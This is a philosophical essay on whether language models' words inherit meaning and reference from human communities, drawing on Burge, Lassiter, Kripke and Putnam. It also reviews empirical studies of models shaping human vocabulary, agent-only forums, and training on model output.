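If a model keeps calling thighs arthritic whatever anyone tells it, its word "arthritis" may still have its usual meaning, just as it may for a stubborn patient who insists that his doctors are wrong. Burge's patient would have had his belief even if he had died before he could accept the correction, and pure externalists think he didn't need to be disposed to accept it.

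The result also matters less on some theories of borrowed reference than on others. Under the principle that *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* calls Weak Deference, a speaker can borrow a word's reference just by picking the word up from a community, so a model's reaction to later corrections is irrelevant to what its words mean. If Kripke is right that a speaker must also intend to keep the word's reference, accepting a correction could be evidence of that intention but doesn't guarantee it.

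Being disposed to accept the right corrections is also not enough for shared meaning. A simple glossary program could store a definition for each word, replace it when the medical association sends a new one, and ignore changes from everyone else. It could keep temporary definitions in a separate file and delete them at the end of each session. With a few stock phrases, such as "My earlier statement was false", it could produce much of what the table lists under deference, but hardly anyone would conclude that it has the concept of arthritis. A language model can do far more, such as apply a corrected definition to a patient whose symptoms nobody has described in those terms before. That skill is better evidence that the model has the concept than its willingness to accept the correction.

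The test also can't show what a model's word refers to. Two identical models, one from each of Burge's communities, would get the same score even if externalism is true of them and "arthritis" applies to more conditions in one model's output than in the other's.

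## Whose usage would a model inherit, and can models change it?

Burge's patient lives in one community, and his word "arthritis" means what that community uses it to mean. A model's training text comes from millions of people who don't all use words the same way. *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation* (Lassiter 2008) gives the example of a New Zealander who says that tea will be at 6:30, meaning dinner, to a foreign guest who expects a hot drink. If a model's words get their meanings from the people who wrote its training text, we need to know which of those people's usage determines the meanings.

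Mandelkern and Linzen accept in a note that a model may belong to many speech communities at once and that this could make the reference of its words highly indeterminate. They add that the same is probably true of people on a smaller scale. The comparison is limited because a model has to rely on clues in the conversation to tell which community it is talking to. A foreigner who has lived in New Zealand for years belongs to two communities, but she usually knows which one she is talking to.

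Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, mention the stranger possibility that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" may depend partly on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training data, extracts and stores text. They add that a theory of this kind has to explain why the facts it relies on could give rise to content at all. Nobody should believe, for example, that a rock is saying that it's snowing because of where its quartz crystals are. The archive's software is a poor candidate by this test because, although it affects whose sentences a model learns from, those sentences got their meanings from the people who wrote them.

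### Nine hundred uses against one hundred

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training text contains the word "arthritis" 1,000 times. Of these uses, 100 are by medical authors who apply the word only to joints. The other 900 are loose uses by people who call any lasting ache arthritis, and 450 of those are about a thigh or another body part that isn't a joint.

A model that learned these proportions exactly, and had no other information, would give a 45% probability to continuing "She has arthritis in her" with something other than a joint. Training would discourage it from following the doctors' usage instead. If we count only whether the next word names a joint, a model that gave the other continuations a probability of 1% would have an average error of about 2.1 over the thousand uses, compared with about 0.7 for a model that matched the proportions.

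In practice the model would have other clues. It would learn to name a joint nearly every time in a passage that reads like a medical journal, and only about half the time in a casual post about aches and pains. So it would learn both usages and where each is likely to occur, but predicting text wouldn't require it to treat either one as correct.

A social externalist may side with the 100. If the 900 loose uses come from people who would accept a doctor's correction, as Burge's patient did, then "arthritis" has one meaning throughout the text and 450 of the sentences are false. A model that imitated those sentences would repeat a common mistake. But if these people would instead ignore the correction and keep talking to each other as before, they may have their own word with a wider extension, and what they say about their thighs could be true.

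The counts are the same in both cases, but the speakers relate to the doctors differently. Text shows this difference only occasionally, for example when someone writes that she thought she had arthritis in her thigh until her doctor explained what the word meant. A model could learn from such remarks that people treat doctors as authorities on "arthritis" and nobody as an authority on "tea", which it couldn't learn just by counting how often people apply each word to each thing.

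### Choosing a community

Lassiter doubts that communities with definite borders exist. In the Indian subcontinent, each village's speech differs slightly from the next village's all the way from Assam to Afghanistan. Neighbours everywhere along the route understand each other, but people who live far apart often don't, and there is no point where one community stops and another begins. Lassiter concludes that a community can't be something that exists independently of its members and determines what their words mean.

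Lassiter's alternative borrows from sociolinguistics, which has found that people adjust their speech to the groups they want to identify with. He thinks a speaker "projects" a community by being disposed to defer to some people and not to others, and that these dispositions determine what her words mean. He extends Burge's story about the patient, whom he calls Jim. Jim accepts the doctor's correction but goes on talking about his arthritic thigh at home, where his family and neighbours use the word as he does. Lassiter thinks Jim is switching dialects, so that his "arthritis" has the narrow meaning when he talks to the doctor and the wider one when he talks to his wife.

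This explains how one person can belong to several communities without confusion, but it gives the speaker a lot of control. Cappelen and Deutsch's character who thinks religious gurus are the experts on arthritis would apparently mean by "arthritis" whatever the gurus mean, even if she wants everyone else to understand her. Lassiter might accept that, since he allows that Humpty Dumpty can use "glory" to mean a nice knock-down argument, as long as he is willing to isolate himself socially.

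Lassiter's account is harder to apply to a language model, which may not want to identify with anybody. A chatbot can answer a rheumatologist in Boston and a farmer in New Zealand at the same time. If belonging to a community requires wanting to belong, a model without that desire has no community, and on this account nothing determines what its words mean. But something other than a desire to belong could determine which community's usage applies to the model.

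Post-training is one thing that can change which part of a word's history a model's use continues, though it doesn't change the history itself. If raters reward answers that restrict "arthritis" to joints, the model will come to follow the 100 medical uses, even though its training text also included the 900 loose ones.

A system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation to tell the model what role to play, could have a similar effect for a single product. If the prompt describes the model as an assistant in a rheumatology clinic, we have a reason to read "arthritis" in its answers as the clinic uses the word. The user's dialect also matters. If someone in Wellington asks what to cook for tea and the model suggests roast chicken, "tea" in its answer surely means dinner.

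These influences can conflict. Suppose a user tells the clinic's chatbot that the arthritis in her thigh is playing up, and it replies, "Arthritis often feels worse in cold weather." The reply might be about the disease the clinic treats or about what the user calls arthritis. A nurse who said this would know which she meant, or could decide when asked. There may be no fact about which the model meant, and its reply could mislead the user about her thigh even if it is true in the clinic's sense.

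### When usage moves on

Communities also change their usage, sometimes within a few years. *DHPLT* (2026) compares which words a given word most resembles in web text from three periods. "Remote" changed most between 2011–2015 and 2020–2021, when it began to refer specifically to remote work. The English word "AI" became associated with ChatGPT and "generative AI" only in the text from 2024 onwards. The change in "remote" looks like a new sense, but "AI" may have kept its meaning, since people could have been talking about artificial intelligence throughout and just had new examples of it.

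A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Suppose doctors then widen "arthritis" to cover some ailments outside the joints, and everybody else follows them. A model trained before the change prints, "Arthritis affects only the joints." If its words keep the meanings they had in the training text, the sentence is true, but every reader will misunderstand it. If its words mean what its current users mean by them, the sentence is now false, even though the model hasn't changed.

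McKinsey's sleeper, who slept through the rheumatologists' vote, seems to wake up with the old concept, and Burge lets a person who moves to Twin Earth keep the old contents for a while. This period ends because people pick up the new usage by talking to their new neighbours. A model with fixed parameters doesn't pick anything up permanently, so its words might keep their old meanings indefinitely, as the words in an old letter do. But unlike a letter, a model answers questions, and when a patient asks about her arthritis in the new sense, it seems more natural to read the model's reply in her sense. A model that can search the web may also find the new definition, which would make it more like the sleeper after he has read the newspaper.

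Lassiter's account has the advantage of explaining how a mistake can become correct usage. "Bead" comes from an Old English word for a prayer. People counted prayers on a rosary, and some learners who heard them talk of counting their beads thought the word meant the little balls on the string. On Lassiter's account, these learners were wrong as long as they would have deferred to speakers who used the word for prayers. They became right when they began to identify with each other as a group and defer to one another about the word. The same could happen if a model misuses a word and enough people pick up the mistake.

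### What models have done to people's vocabulary

People have picked up words from models. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, examined more than 14 million abstracts of biomedical papers. They used each word's frequency in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, to project its frequency in 2024. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. The words that became unexpectedly common in 2024 were nearly all matters of style, such as "crucial" and "showcasing", whereas those that became unexpectedly common during the Covid pandemic were nearly all about subject matter, such as "respiratory".

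Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated the share of papers written with a model's help. If a share *p* of papers would have contained a word anyway, and a share *q* actually do, then at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of the papers must have had a model's help. The word "these" would have been expected to appear in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 and appeared in 50%, so the minimum is 0.17/0.67, or about a quarter. By combining many such words and looking at whole papers, they estimated the share for that month at 89%. Papers from countries where most people aren't native English speakers used to contain far fewer of these words, but by 2025 they contained nearly as many as papers from English-speaking countries.

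A word can get into a paper this way without entering its author's vocabulary, so speech is better evidence. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed unscripted conversation in 824,634 podcast episodes. They compared the frequency of "delve" with that of a blend of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers on science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more than this comparison predicted. Its use later fell below the predicted level, after the press had made the word known as a sign of machine-written text and newer GPT models had largely stopped using it.

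*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in the words that models favour in unscripted speech, but warns that models may only have amplified changes already under way. Yakura and colleagues have some evidence against this. They found no comparable acceleration when they repeated the analysis with earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When the participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

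None of this shows that any word has changed its meaning. Someone who switches from "cup" to "mug" has chosen a different word for the same object, and "delve" can become 28 times as common without changing its meaning.

Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, come closer to measuring a change in meaning. They compared how often words appeared, and in what contexts, in 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. In the later papers, "utilize" less often meant using something to its fullest potential and more often had the broader sense of simply using it. "Ensure" shifted towards a narrower sense, guaranteeing quality. The shifts were small. Of the uses of "utilize" that they grouped under the broader sense, 56% came from the later papers. Since models helped to write many of the later papers, the results may reflect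 how models use "utilize" rather than what researchers now take it to mean.

### From habit to norm

*Technohybridism* examines when changes like these would affect the norms of a language. It starts from a consequence of social externalism that philosophers seldom draw when discussing models. If a community's practices help determine what its words mean, a technology that takes part in those practices can change those meanings. Models learn from text that people wrote under norms about how to use words. People then adopt some of what models write, and it becomes part of the usage that other people, and perhaps later models, learn from.

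According to *Technohybridism*, a model can't create a norm just by repeating a phrase, because norms come from what people do with the phrase. It lists three signs that a habit has become a norm: people correct those who depart from it, they expect each other to follow it, and institutions write it into their documents. In its example, teachers adopt a model's wording for their assessment criteria, whether or not they know where it came from. The wording ends up in the official marking scheme, and students who express themselves differently lose marks.

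A language model could help bring about Burge's second community. Suppose a widely used model describes some aching thighs as arthritic. Hospitals copy its wording into their leaflets, examiners begin to mark medical students down for restricting "arthritis" to joints, and dictionaries adopt the broader definition. The word would then apply to more conditions, and a patient who said he had arthritis in his thigh could be right. The model's earlier sentences would still have been false when it produced them, just as the first people who called the balls on a rosary "beads" were mistaken.

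*Technohybridism* argues that models are more likely than individual speakers to cause such changes, because millions of people get their wording from the same few systems and so tend to change their usage in the same direction. This gives developers some power over usage, since people can't adopt wording that a model never offers them. The paper cites an experiment in which a model's suggestions made Indian participants' writing more Western in style, but acknowledges that there is no evidence so far of change in concepts and definitions.

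"Arthritis" is probably among the last words whose meaning models would change, since doctors have a definition and reasons to defend it. Models are more likely to change the meaning of words like "utilize", which no official group defends, but for the same reason those changes would matter less.

### Could people defer to a model?

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that some AI systems already play much the same role as human authorities, because they know more than their users about certain subjects or at least give reliable advice on them. That would justify epistemic deference, but it wouldn't follow that anyone's words have the meanings they have for the model.

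Suppose a student asks a chatbot what "synecdoche" means and adopts its answer. She seems to be using the chatbot like a dictionary, to find out what other people mean by the word. If she learns that the answer was wrong, she will probably say she misunderstood the word, as the schoolboy Alf might have done when the linguist corrected him. She defers semantically to scholars of rhetoric and uses the chatbot only to learn their usage. The chatbot would be an authority on the word in its own right if people kept using its definition even after learning that the scholars rejected it.

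A model could have more authority over a word that people don't have yet. Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that searches medical records, weather data and much else to find out why people in a certain place are dying younger, and identifies a factor we have no name for. We could introduce the word "gloobish" and let it mean "has whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", but we would learn little about the feature from that definition. We would want "gloobish" to stand for the feature itself, as "elm" stands for elms even for people who can't recognise one. Cappelen and Dever think this may require deferring to the system, and they worry that we might not be able to. Perhaps we can defer only to someone whose knowledge we respect, and the system may have no knowledge.

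Putnam's account of "water" suggests a way around this, at least if the factor turns out to be something like a disease. Doctors could start with the cases the system classifies as gloobish and use the word for whatever condition most of them share. The word would refer to that condition even if the system had no knowledge, and doctors could later discover that some of the system's cases weren't gloobish. They would rely on the system to find samples, but not to settle what "gloobish" applies to. If the cases had nothing in common except the system's grouping, its classifications might be the only standard.

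### Models that learn from models

Models can also pass words to each other. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, studied MoltBook, a forum whose members are all AI agents. More than 500 agents adopted the word "crustafarian" for a follower of a religion that agents had founded on the forum. They had no earlier human usage of the word to inherit, so if it refers to anyone, the agents' own use must be part of the explanation.

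Lin and colleagues represented each word by the words that appeared near it each week, and found that usage on MoltBook drifted about twice as fast as on two human forums. The size of a word's shift in one period helped to predict its next shift on the human forums, but not significantly on MoltBook. They suggest that conversations on MoltBook don't lastingly change the models behind the agents, so conventions have little chance to build up. They had only eight weeks of data, and a forum where topics change quickly might show a similar pattern. But the results give some reason to doubt that models on their own would form a linguistic community with stable standards, even though they can spread a word.

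New models increasingly learn from text that older models wrote. *Technohybridism* cites Shumailov and colleagues, who found that when developers train each model indiscriminately on the output of earlier ones, the rarer patterns in the original text disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that developers can avoid this by keeping the human text and adding machine-written text to it. Yakura and colleagues point out that human text is no longer a fully independent check, because people now pick up words from models.

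These findings are about which words and patterns a model produces, not what its words refer to. A causal chain could survive many rounds of such training. A photocopy of a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is still about Shakespeare, and if one model can inherit the reference of "Peano" from people, it is hard to see why a second model couldn't inherit it from the first. But if Kripke is right that everyone who passes on a name must intend to keep its reference, and if models have no intentions, the chain breaks at the first model.

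Even then, people could go on referring to Peano. Suppose a student first hears of him from a chatbot. She will want to use the name as other people use it, and that should be enough to connect her use to theirs, even if the chatbot's own word referred to nobody. She could learn the name in the same way from a parrot that had picked it up from a logician. But if the chatbot made the name up, there is no earlier use for her to continue.

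Mistakes are a more serious threat than the number of links. If a model mixes up two people with the same name, and later models and readers learn about them only from its output, the name's reference could shift from one to the other, much as the reference of "Madagascar" shifted from the mainland to the island.

In the invented text about arthritis, 100 of the 1,000 uses were medical. Suppose each new model learns only from the previous model's output and produces the rarer usage half as often as it appeared in its training text. The medical uses fall to 50, then 25, and after seven rounds fewer than one is left. The word might still refer to the disease of the joints, because doctors still use it that way and other people defer to them. The latest model would have inherited the word's reference but almost none of the information needed to apply the word correctly. If the doctors had also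 learned the word from such models, and nobody was left to correct them, the loose usage would have become the correct one.
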